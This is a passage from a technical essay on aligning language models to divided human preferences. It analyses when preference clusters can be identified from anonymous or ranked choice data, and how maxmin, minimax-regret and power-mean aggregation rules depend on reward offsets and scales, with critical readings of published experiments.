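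Pooled data can at least show that a single reward model doesn't fit. Dong and colleagues use the cycle sum to check this. For three responses, it adds the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. If everyone follows the same Bradley-Terry model, the reward gaps cancel and the sum is 0. Suppose 90% of annotators pick A over B nine times in ten, and B over C nine times in ten, while the other 10% have the reversed tastes. The pooled figures are 82% for each of these pairs and 89% for A over C. A single reward model that matched the first two figures would put the third at 95%. The cycle sum is about 0.9, so a single Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. Clusters are only one possible explanation, because the same three percentages would appear if every annotator had the majority's tastes but answered a fifth of the questions at random.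 If annotators split into equal halves with opposite tastes, the cycle sum is always 0 and the developer gets no warning.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that, without the Bradley-Terry assumption, anonymous two-way choices on a single pair identify only the average preference. The analysis allows for annotators who would have called a tie or declined to answer if the form had let them. A 50:50 split could come from annotators who all choose at random, two equal groups that always choose opposite responses, or annotators who all wanted to decline. A 90:10 split could come from a population in which everyone picks the popular response nine times in ten, or from one in which a tenth of the people always pick the other response and the rest always pick the popular one.

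### Choices among three responses

Adding a third response can reveal opposite preferences that cancel out in a choice between two. Suppose response A is worth 2 more than B or C to half of the annotators, and 2 less to the other half. When the choice is between A and B, the two halves pick A 88% and 12% of the time, which averages to 50%. When all three are on offer, they pick A 79% and 6% of the time, which averages to 43%. Indifferent annotators would pick A only a third of the time. The average is higher than a third because liking A can raise its chance of being picked by up to 67 percentage points, whereas disliking it can lower that chance by at most 33.

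A mild preference for A shared by all annotators could also produce 43%, so one set of three responses isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. A second set containing A, a close copy of A, and B can distinguish them. Annotators who share the mild preference pick B 25% of the time, while the divided annotators pick it 43% of the time because half of them dislike both A and its copy.

The general result comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012 for the random-coefficients logit model. In this model, each person has their own weight vector, drawn from an unknown distribution, and picks a response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for preference data. One choice per person, from an unlimited number of people, identifies the whole distribution of weight vectors under four conditions:

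- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- The features of the responses vary over an open set around zero, which means that they can change by small amounts in every direction.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- The moments of the distribution are finite and don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition). Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

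The theorem only requires annotators to name their favourite, and it doesn't assume that they fall into clusters. But it does assume that the features are known and the rewards are linear in them, whereas a reward model has to learn its features from the same data. The independence assumption is doubtful when people write their own prompts, for the same reason as in EM-DPO's E-step. The theorem also concerns the population, so a developer could learn the distribution of tastes without knowing where any particular annotator falls in it.

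A three-way choice can distinguish a reversed minority from random answering, but the difference may be small. In the earlier example with a 10% minority, if the majority values A at 2 more than B or C, annotators pick A 71.5% of the time. If everyone instead shares the majority's taste but answers a fifth of the questions at random, they pick A 69.6% of the time.

### Theorems for a fixed number of clusters

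Clustering methods assume $K$ clusters, which is much more restrictive than allowing an arbitrary distribution of tastes, so weaker data might be enough to identify the clusters. Most theorems about identifying clusters establish generic identifiability, which means that the clusters are identifiable except at special parameter values that together have zero volume. Rewards drawn at random would practically never take those values.

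Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable from two-way choices if there are at least five responses and the data give the pooled probability for every pair. The annotators can be anonymous and make one choice each. Five is the minimum because the data must supply at least as many probabilities as there are unknowns. With two clusters and $n$ responses, there are $2(n-1)$ reward gaps and one mixture weight, or $2n-1$ unknowns, and the data supply $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities. Four responses give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9. The same count for $K$ clusters requires at least $2K+1$ responses, although Zhang and colleagues proved sufficiency only for $K = 2$.

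Exact opposites are among the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues describe one population in which half the people like responses 1 and 2 and the other half dislike both. In a second population, half like response 1 and dislike response 2, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone is indifferent between the remaining responses. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations, however many responses there are. The theorem excludes such cases as pathological because an arbitrarily small change to the rewards removes them. However, the coin-flip identity shows that recovery then relies on everyone following the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no careless answers.

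More is known about rankings. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by having the annotator pick a favourite from all the responses with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then a favourite from those left, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, showed that when annotators rank $m$ responses, $K$ clusters are not identifiable for all parameter values if $m \le 2K-1$. For two clusters, four responses are always enough. Generic identifiability is much easier to get, and holds for $m \ge 6$ if $K$ is at most the factorial of $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor$. This allows 2 clusters with six responses, 6 with eight and 24 with ten.

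Zhao and colleagues used their result to question a well-known analysis of an Irish election, which had fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Four blocs can be fully identifiable only with at least eight candidates, and the theorem on generic identifiability applies only with six or more. A quite different set of blocs might therefore fit the same ballots equally well.

Annotators don't always have to rank every response for clusters to be identifiable. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), two clusters over four or more responses can be identified from each person's top three, from top-two rankings combined with two-way comparisons, from single choices from sets of two, three and four responses, or from rankings of four responses at a time.

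All of these theorems assume a fixed list of responses to one prompt, judged by many people. A typical preference record holds a prompt and two responses, and if nobody compares other responses to that prompt, the data for that prompt can't separate two clusters. The developer has to link prompts through shared features. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) shows that with two or more clusters, mixtures with features are never identifiable for all parameter values, but that two clusters are generically identifiable under a further condition.

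They also show by example that a model can fit the data and still be wrong about people. Two consumers choose between two cars that differ in price and fuel economy. Two sets of weights predict the same choices, but under one set richer people like a high price and under the other they dislike it. If we add a third car that is as cheap as the first and has the fuel economy of the second, the two sets give different predictions about whether the richer consumer prefers it to the second car. This matters for language models because the reward model has to score responses that no annotator has compared.

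*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) applies the $2K-1$ limit to language-model data. In its example, half of the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. A population in which half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D would have the same distribution of rankings for any two or three of the responses. The two populations differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and only a ranking of all four shows this.

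They then trained a small language model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters) on synthetic rankings of two to eight responses with two to four clusters, and checked how often it put a ranking in the right cluster. With two-way comparisons, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing for three and four clusters, but the model recovered the clusters from longer rankings. Part of this result is unrelated to identifiability. A two-way choice has only two outcomes, so even someone who knew every cluster's rewards exactly could sort single choices among four equally sized clusters correctly at most half the time.

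Li and colleagues propose to lengthen short rankings without collecting more annotations. They generate extra responses with the untrained base model and place them below the ones that annotators ranked. They report that over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones. However, their identifiability proof covers data in which any response in the enlarged set can rank first, and a generated response never ranks first in the data they construct. No annotator has judged the added responses, so what they contribute depends on the assumption that they rank below the annotated ones.

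### Several choices from the same annotator

Annotator identifiers can substitute for longer rankings. In the example with four responses, a developer could ask each person to choose between A and B and then between C and D, and see which choices the same people tend to make. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier methods for learning mixtures relied on such groups of comparisons, known to come from the same person or the same type of person.

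With enough comparisons from each annotator, a developer doesn't need clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one annotator's weights are identifiable if the feature differences between the compared responses span every direction. Each comparison gives one linear equation, in which the weighted feature difference equals the log-odds of the choice, so there must be at least as many different comparisons as weights. A single answer doesn't reveal the log-odds, so the annotator has to answer far more questions than there are weights. The researchers conclude that this is unrealistic for reward models with many features.

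Detecting that a population is divided takes much less data. Suppose two halves of the population have opposite tastes, and each person makes two choices, picking the response they like better 90% of the time. A person's two choices match the same half's tastes 82% of the time, compared with 50% for people who answer at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove a general version for repeated answers to the same question. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer, is half the variance in people's stable preferences.

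Asking people the same question twice also shows whether the 10% minority exists. If it does, people contradict themselves 18% of the time in this example. If everyone shares one taste and answers a fifth of the questions at random, they contradict themselves 30% of the time. Two different people disagree 30% of the time in either case.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a small calibration subset and letting annotators abstain, to reveal ties and refusals. They test this on synthetic data built from the proofs, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how people behave. The proofs assume that a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which would make the population look more divided than it is.

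### An experiment with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of three-way choices on simulated users. Their dataset had 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A personality is a list of weights on these traits, in that order. Personality 1 is (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), personality 2 is its exact opposite, and personality 3 is (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). They make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the users. Each user chose once, picking the phrase that suited them best from either two or three phrases.

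As in the survey comparison, each cell gives the reward margin and then the accuracy of a method's best policy for that group.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.977 / 0.760 | 1.226 / 0.773 | 0.696 / 0.710 |
| EM-DPO, three-way | 0.152 / 0.584 | 0.423 / 0.584 | 0.729 / 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, two-way | 0.116 / 0.515 | 0.134 / 0.550 | 0.585 / 0.651 |
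| k-means, three-way | 0.246 / 0.560 | 0.257 / 0.562 | 0.688 / 0.591 |
| k-means, two-way | 0.222 / 0.544 | 0.223 / 0.547 | 0.546 / 0.584 |
| Pooled model | 0.031 / 0.532 | 0.020 / 0.512 | 0.228 / 0.666 |

The pooled model's results match the proof. Personalities 1 and 2 have opposite preferences that cancel, so the only signal in the two-way data comes from personality 3. The pooled model's accuracy is 0.666 for personality 3 and close to chance for the other two. Two-way EM-DPO raises the mean accuracy for personalities 1 and 2 only from 0.522 to 0.533. With three-way choices, EM-DPO reaches 0.584 for both.

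That is still far below the 0.760 and 0.773 of the models trained on true labels. Averaged over the three personalities, accuracy is 0.570 for the pooled model, 0.601 for three-way EM-DPO and 0.748 with true labels, so the best clustering method closes about a sixth of the gap. Chidambaram and colleagues, who report no error bars, describe three-way EM-DPO as the best method on both measures. This is true of average accuracy, but k-means with three-way choices has a larger margin for personality 1, and the pooled model is more accurate than every clustering method for personality 3.

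The gap to true labels doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that unlimited data are enough to identify the clusters. EM-DPO had limited data and can stop at a poor solution. The experiment also falls outside the theorem's conditions, which require features that vary continuously around zero. Each phrase has a non-zero score on at most one of five traits, so the feature vectors take at most 11 values. Three personalities may still be recoverable from 11 kinds of phrase, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. I take the table as evidence that three-way choices help a little when opposites are present, and that one choice per person leaves most of the problem unsolved.

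### Minorities that no worst-off rule can find

When a dataset has no annotator identifiers, each record is effectively a separate annotator who made one choice. If each record has two responses, this is the setting of the first proof. The clustering algorithm still returns $K$ clusters, and if two sets of clusters fit equally well, the algorithm's starting point determines which set the maxmin objective is applied to.

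Switching to the average rule doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. In the earlier example with two groups, the pooled choices favoured response A although the average reward favoured B. A uniform population whose average reward favours A can produce the same choices.

Exactly opposite preferences may be unrealistic, since annotators who disagree about politics mostly agree that an answer should be fluent and accurate. This shared taste makes a division visible in principle. Suppose one response is better written, which adds 2 to everyone's reward, so 88% of annotators pick it. If it also takes a political side, which adds 3 for half of them and subtracts 3 for the other half, only 63% pick it. But the same drop could occur if people simply answered less consistently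 on political questions, and a developer without annotator identifiers can't easily rule this out.

With annotator identifiers, a few comparisons per person can be enough to show that a division exists, because the mixture combines evidence across people. The PRISM data, for example, contain about five conversations per participant, which is too few to estimate each person's weights on many features, so the developer must assume that people fall into a small number of types. A minority that differs from everyone else only on subjects its members were never asked about cannot be detected, with or without identifiers.

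The minority most at risk is one whose tastes reverse the majority's in a dataset of anonymous two-way choices. Its members look like noise in the majority's answers, so a developer who expects careless annotators has no reason to give them a cluster, and a rule that protects the worst-off cluster can't protect them. Even if 40% of the annotators have exactly reversed tastes, the data are the same as those from a uniform population that answers four in five questions at random.

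## How the worst-off rule works on the clusters' rewards

Suppose the clustering has worked and the developer has a reward model for each of $K$ clusters. Under the maxmin objective, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the lowest cluster reward, $\min_k R_k(\pi)$, minus the KL penalty. The penalty is the same for every cluster, so only the rewards determine which cluster is worst off. But comparisons determine each cluster's rewards only up to an additive constant, so which cluster is worst off can depend on constants that the annotators had no part in setting.

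### The training loop

Once EM has produced the reward models, Chakraborty and colleagues solve this problem iteratively. In each round, the reward models score the current policy's answers to a batch of prompts, and the developer picks the cluster with the lowest average score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then updates the policy to increase that cluster's reward minus the penalty.

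Each round's update depends only on the cluster with the lowest average reward, so a response that this cluster likes becomes more likely, however much the other clusters dislike it. Another cluster affects training only when its average becomes the lowest. The averages are estimated from a sample of responses, so the loop can pick the wrong cluster when two averages are close.

The loop averages each cluster's reward across all prompts and then takes the minimum of those averages, rather than taking a minimum for each prompt. Suppose cluster 1's reward is 2 on nine topics and −8 on the tenth, while cluster 2's reward is 0.9 on all ten. Cluster 1's average is 1, which is higher than cluster 2's, so the loop optimizes cluster 2's reward and doesn't target cluster 1's low reward on the tenth topic.

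### A weight for each cluster

The lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average of them, because the cheapest choice of weights puts everything on the smallest number. So

$$\min_k R_k(\pi) = \min_{\lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(\pi), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1$$

The objective then becomes a game in which the policy tries to raise the weighted average and the weights try to lower it. It is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter, as Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show with a standard minimax theorem. For fixed weights, finding the best policy is ordinary RLHF with the single reward $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k$. Inserting its known solution leaves a function of the weights alone:

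$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\, e^{\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

A developer can minimise $D$ and then train once, on the weighted reward. Estimating $D$ takes only responses from the starting model, scored by each reward model. Huang, Li and colleagues used this method for a related problem, where the weights belong to safety constraints, in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). They proved that the corresponding function is convex in the weights. Their weights settled after about 600 prompts with 128 responses per prompt. When the constraints were strict, the weights came out too large with fewer than 100 responses per prompt.

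Huang and colleagues state in an appendix that the MaxMin-RLHF solution puts all the weight on one cluster. If so, a developer could skip the search over weights, compute $D$ for each cluster alone, and train for the cluster with the lowest $D$.

Two exactly opposed clusters show that this is wrong in general. Take one prompt with two responses that the starting model gives equally often, and let $\beta = 1$. Cluster 1 scores the responses 1 and −1, and cluster 2 scores them −1 and 1. If cluster 1 has weight $\lambda$, the combined rewards are $2\lambda - 1$ and $-(2\lambda - 1)$, so

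$$D(\lambda) = \log \frac{e^{2\lambda-1} + e^{-(2\lambda-1)}}{2}$$

The highest combined reward a policy can reach, after the penalty, is 0.43 when either cluster has all the weight, 0.12 when the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and 0 when they are equal. The minimum is therefore at equal weights, where the combined reward is zero, the policy stays at the starting model, and each cluster's average reward is 0. No policy can raise the lower average above 0, because the two averages always add up to zero. The shortcut would instead train for one of the clusters. The policy would give that cluster's favourite response 88% of the time, the other cluster's average would fall to −0.76, and the maxmin objective would be −1.09 after the penalty.

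If the policy never changes, the lowest weighted average puts all the weight on the cluster with the lowest average reward. But the policy responds to the weights, so the quantity being minimized is a convex function of them, and its minimum can split the weight among several clusters. All the weight goes to cluster $k$ only if cluster $k$ is still the lowest under the policy trained for it alone. Otherwise several clusters share the weight and, at the solution, tie for the lowest average reward.

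Wang and colleagues found such a solution in practice. They trained one version of Llama 3.2 3B to write positive film reviews and another to write short ones, then searched for the best weights, which were 0.386 for positivity and 0.614 for brevity. In a larger experiment with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the weight on humour went to about zero. They chose these objectives in advance and adjusted the rewards as described below, but the mathematics is the same for clusters found in choice data.

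Each round of the training loop updates the policy for only one cluster, but this is consistent with shared weights because, over many small updates, the share of rounds a cluster receives acts as its weight. In the example, the loop would alternate between the two clusters and keep the policy near 50:50. Large updates would make the policy swing back and forth, and Huang and colleagues note that methods that alternate between updating a policy and updating weights need not converge.

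### Rewards without a common zero

Adding 3 to both of cluster 2's scores in the last example makes them 2 and 4. This doesn't change its choice probabilities, which depend only on the gap between the scores. But cluster 2's lowest score is now above cluster 1's highest, so cluster 1 is worst off under every policy and gets all the weight. The policy moves from 50:50 to putting 88% on cluster 1's preferred response, the same as if it were optimized for cluster 1 alone.

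The problem can arise even when the clusters' opposing preferences differ in strength. Suppose cluster 1 scores response a at 2 and response b at 1, while cluster 2 scores a at 0 and b at 0.5. Members of cluster 1 then pick a 73% of the time, and members of cluster 2 pick b 62% of the time. If the policy must choose one response and we ignore the penalty, the rule works out as follows.

| | Response a | Response b | Maxmin picks |
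|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.5 | b |
| Cluster 2, plus 3 | 3 | 3.5 | |
| Lowest after the change | 2 | 1 | a |

Adding the same constant to every cluster's rewards would do no harm, but each cluster has its own reward model, fitted to its own data, and so its own constant. The loss is the same whatever the constant is, so the constant depends on the network's starting point and the course of training. If all the reward models start from similar pretrained networks, their constants may stay close together, but the loss doesn't keep them there, and the published training loop has no step that aligns them.

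The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 points to every answer about cooking and none to answers about law, and still predict the same choices. A cluster's average reward includes the average of these constants.

Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one reward model scores every response lower than the others do. The policy then depends entirely on that model, not just largely, as they say, because that cluster has the lowest average reward whatever the policy does. The developer would have trained for a single cluster, picked by accident, even though the rule is meant to protect everyone.

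### Minimax regret

Measuring each cluster from its own best outcome removes the constant. Chidambaram and colleagues define the regret of cluster $k$ as

$$\mathrm{Reg}_k(\pi) = R_k(\pi_k) - R_k(\pi)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy trained for cluster $k$ alone, and look for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, again with a KL penalty. A constant added to cluster $k$'s rewards appears in both terms and cancels, even if it varies by prompt.

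In the example, response a has a regret of 0 for cluster 1 and 0.5 for cluster 2, while response b has a regret of 1 for cluster 1 and 0 for cluster 2. The largest regret is 0.5 for a and 1 for b, so the rule picks a. Adding 3 to cluster 2's scores does not change this choice.

Multiplying a cluster's scores can change which response the rule picks. If we multiply cluster 2's original scores by 4, they become 0 and 2. Cluster 2 now has a regret of 2 under response a, while cluster 1 still has a regret of 1 under b, so the rule picks b.

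Unlike adding a constant, multiplying cluster 2's rewards changes its members' choices. They now pick b 88% of the time instead of 62%, so the data do determine the scale. But the scale is hard to interpret, because sharper choices could come from people who care more, read more carefully, or share a clearer idea of the task. The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish these causes, and minimax regret gives more protection to the cluster with the sharper choices whatever the cause. Both minimax regret and the average rule require the clusters' gains and losses to be in the same units.

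Clusters that mix people with different preferences lose influence for the same reason. If a fifth of the members of the sharper cluster 2 prefer a as strongly as the others prefer b, the cluster as a whole picks b 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.99 instead of 2. The largest regret is then 0.99 for a and 1 for b, so the rule switches back to a by a narrow margin.

### Three ways to compute the regret solution

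EM-DPO produces a policy for each cluster but no reward models. The rewards that these policies imply are enough to compute regret. Regret can be negative because $\pi_k$ maximizes cluster $k$'s reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a policy that moves further may earn more of that reward than $\pi_k$ does. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regrets as zero.

The direct algorithm generates responses from the current policy in every round and scores them with all $K$ cluster policies, which takes a lot of memory and computing time. A version that needs less computation trains no new policy. It answers with cluster policy $k$ some fraction of the time and chooses the fractions to minimise the largest regret. In the original example, answering with cluster 1's favourite (a) two thirds of the time gives both clusters a regret of 1/3, which is lower than the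 largest regret from either response alone.

The version they tested trains a new policy by reweighting annotators. It starts with equal cluster weights $\lambda_k = 1/K$ and repeats these steps 20 times:

1. Give annotator $i$ the weight $\sum_k \lambda_k \gamma_{ik}$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that EM gave for the annotator belonging to cluster $k$.
2. Train with weighted DPO on 250 batches of 32 comparisons.
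3. Measure the regret of each cluster under the new policy.
4. Set each cluster's weight in proportion to $e^{0.01 \times \mathrm{Reg}_k}$.

The annotator weights make a cluster's influence depend on its size, which the objective leaves out. Each annotator's probabilities add up to 1, so when the clusters have equal weights, every annotator counts equally. The first round is therefore ordinary pooled training, and each cluster's influence starts out proportional to its size. That influence changes slowly. Under the formula as printed, a cluster with a regret of 3 gets only 3% more weight than a cluster with none. Even if the increases compound over all 20 rounds, as they do in the usual form of this method, the first cluster's weight reaches only about 1.8 times the second's. A cluster with 3% of the annotators would need 20 times the weight of a cluster with 60% to match its influence.

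### Other ways to normalise the rewards

Regret is one of several ways to give clusters a common zero. Researchers have also subtracted each cluster's lowest possible score, or applied Z-normalisation, which subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Huang and colleagues measure safety scores as gains over the starting model, which removes any offset that depends only on the prompt.

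The table applies these to the two-response example. Each cell shows how often the best policy gives response a when it can mix the two responses. The starting model gives each response half the time, and there is no penalty.

| Rule | Original scores | Cluster 2 plus 3 | Cluster 2 times 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin on raw scores | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Maxmin after subtracting each cluster's lowest score | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
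| Maxmin on gains over the starting model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maxmin on Z-normalised scores | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The added constant doesn't affect any of the adjusted rules, but they can lead to different mixes of a and b. When cluster 2's choices become sharper, minimax regret gives more b, which cluster 2 prefers. Subtracting the lowest score gives more a instead, because cluster 2 now gains more from each b and needs fewer of them to reach a given level. A developer who considers the two adjustments interchangeable could end up favouring the opposite cluster. The lowest score is also hard to find for a language model, because the worst possible response is some string of nonsense that no annotator has judged.

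When rewards are measured as gains over the starting model, the worst-off rule gives a mix of 1/2 because the clusters have opposite preferences. Any move away from the starting mix makes one cluster worse off, so the rule keeps that mix, including any tilt the starting model already had towards one of the clusters.

Z-normalisation removes the scale of each cluster's rewards as well as the constant. This stops clusters with strong preferences from dominating, but it also inflates the scores of a nearly indifferent cluster. A cluster that picks a over b 51% of the time has a reward gap of 0.04, and one that picks a 90% of the time has a gap of 2.2. Z-normalisation makes the two gaps equal by stretching the weak preference 55 times as much as the strong one. If the weak preference is only noise, a worst-off rule would protect it as if it were a real preference.

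Wang and colleagues use a different adjustment, which depends on the penalty:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\, e^{r_k(x,y')/\beta}$$

The subtracted quantity is the highest reward minus penalty that any policy can achieve for cluster $k$ on that prompt. Maxmin on the adjusted rewards is therefore a form of minimax regret in which each cluster's loss includes the penalty. This loss is the alignment gap that Chakraborty and colleagues used for their lower bound.

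The adjustment also allows a simple solution. The best policy is a weighted product of the cluster policies,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

so a developer who already has the $K$ policies needs to find only the weights. The best weights minimise $\mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$. This is zero when one cluster has all the weight, because each policy's probabilities add up to 1, and it is below zero for any mixture of policies that differ. With this adjustment, then, no single cluster ever gets all the weight unless the policies are identical.

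The adjustment only sets the zero point of the rewards, although Wang and colleagues describe it as putting them on a shared scale. With $\beta = 1$, the lowest adjusted score in the original example is −0.28 for a and −0.62 for b, so a wins. When cluster 2's scores are four times as large, the lowest adjusted scores are −1.43 for a and −0.62 for b, so b wins, as under minimax regret.

### Power means with a finite exponent

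A developer who replaces the minimum with a power mean of finite exponent $p$ gets an objective in which every cluster always has some influence. A small rise in cluster $k$'s reward raises the power mean at the rate

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial R_k} = w_k \Big(\frac{R_k}{M_p}\Big)^{p-1}$$

where $w_k$ is the cluster's fixed weight. Suppose two clusters with equal fixed weights have rewards of 2 and 4. The lower cluster has twice the influence of the higher one at $p = 0$ and 64 times at $p = -5$. Under the maxmin rule, it would have all the influence. The power mean therefore changes direction gradually as rewards change, and training shouldn't jump between clusters in the way the loop does when two are nearly tied.

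Cluster size matters again if the fixed weights are the clusters' shares of the annotators. A lower-reward cluster with 10% of the annotators has less influence than the other cluster until $p$ falls below about −2.2. Setting all the fixed weights to $1/K$ removes the effect of size.

The rewards' lack of a fixed zero point is still a problem, and in one respect it is worse here. Adding 10 to both clusters' rewards doesn't affect the maxmin rule, but at $p = -5$ it reduces the lower cluster's influence from 64 times the other's to 2.5 times. The exponential family that Park and colleagues use avoids this, but adding a constant to only one cluster's rewards still acts like a change to that cluster's fixed weight. With $\alpha = -1$, adding 3 to cluster 2's rewards divides its influence relative to the other cluster by 20.

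A developer could also apply a power mean to regrets, which have a natural zero. An exponent above 1 gives larger regrets more influence. As the exponent grows, the result approaches the largest regret. The result would still depend on the choice of scale.

### Win rates for MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the whole procedure on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used the three pairs of simulated groups from their clustering test, labelled P1 to P3, and ran the loop on the two reward models that EM had fitted for each pair. For comparison, they trained policies with PPO on a single pooled reward model, using four ratios of group A to group B. GPT-4, which had also simulated the annotators, compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with the base model's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

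| Group | MaxMin | Pooled 1:1 | Pooled 2:1 | Pooled 6:1 | Pooled 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| P1, group B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 45.1 |
| P2, group A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| P2, group B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
| P3, group A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
| P3, group B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 |

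Averaged over the three pairs, group B wins 57.2% of the time under MaxMin and 45.4% under the pooled model at 10:1. Group A does about as well under MaxMin (56.6%) as under the pooled model at 10:1 (55.0%), so protecting group B did not visibly hurt group A.

That comparison is not like-for-like, however, because the paper gives no ratio for the MaxMin row, and the EM experiment behind it had equal groups. The matching baseline is therefore the pooled model at 1:1, where group B wins 52.9% and group A 55.2%. MaxMin is ahead in all six rows, but by an average of only 2.9 points. If each of the 50 prompts produced one verdict, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so chance could account for most of this lead. The table shows that a pooled model fails a small group, but not that MaxMin would serve a group that made up one eleventh of the annotators, since that group's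 reward model would have to learn from very little data.

The same researchers did include a minority in their small film-review experiment with GPT-2, where the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. But a single policy could satisfy both groups because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about sentiment.

Wang and colleagues provide a less favourable test. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and ran MaxMin-RLHF with Z-normalised scores from three existing reward models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rate on each policy's worst objective, which a maxmin policy should raise. Reward Soups combines the three single-objective models with equal weights.

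| Policy | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-objective policy | 44.4 | 47.6 |
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF did no better than equal weighting, and at the higher penalty it did worse than a policy trained only for helpfulness. Its win rate on the worst objective was below 50% at both penalties, so it lost to the starting model on that objective. The reward models may have disagreed with the GPT judges, or the loop may not have reached the solution, but the experiment doesn't show which. MPO, which finds the weights without reinforcement learning, did better, although its designers also ran the comparison.

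### Regret results for EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their reweighting algorithm on the survey and personality datasets described earlier, using four clusters for each. They compared it with a pooled DPO model and with a policy that mixes the four cluster policies equally.

| Policy | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GlobalOpinionQA* | | | | | |
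| Regret aggregation | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Equal mixture | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| Pooled model | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| *Personality data* | | | | | |
| Regret aggregation | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| Equal mixture | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |
| Pooled model | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |

The aggregated policy's largest regret is 46% lower than the pooled model's on the survey data and 17% lower on the personality data. The researchers describe the second result as almost halving regret, which is true only compared with the equal mixture. On the personality data, cluster 4 does slightly worse than under the pooled model. The rule permits this because cluster 2 has the largest regret.

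The small changes in cluster weights may not explain the whole improvement. Twenty rounds of 250 batches amount to 160,000 comparisons, more than three passes over the survey training data, so longer training could also have helped. The table has no error bars.

All of these regrets are measured on the clusters that EM inferred, with rewards taken from the cluster policies. If EM put people in the wrong clusters, the table can't show it, because the regrets would measure how well the policy served those wrong clusters. On the survey data, the equal mixture loses nothing on cluster 4's reward even though three quarters of the mixture comes from the other clusters' policies, which suggests that at least one cluster is not very distinctive.

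Chidambaram and colleagues interpret the survey columns as countries, reporting no regret for Britain, Indonesia and Pakistan and a modest one for Mexico, but their method gives no reason to expect a cluster to match a country. On the personality data, a one-to-one match is impossible because they built three personalities and fitted four clusters. A stricter test would measure how much each country or personality loses under the aggregated policy, using the true groups' rewards, which are available in a simulation.

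## How the number of clusters changes who is protected

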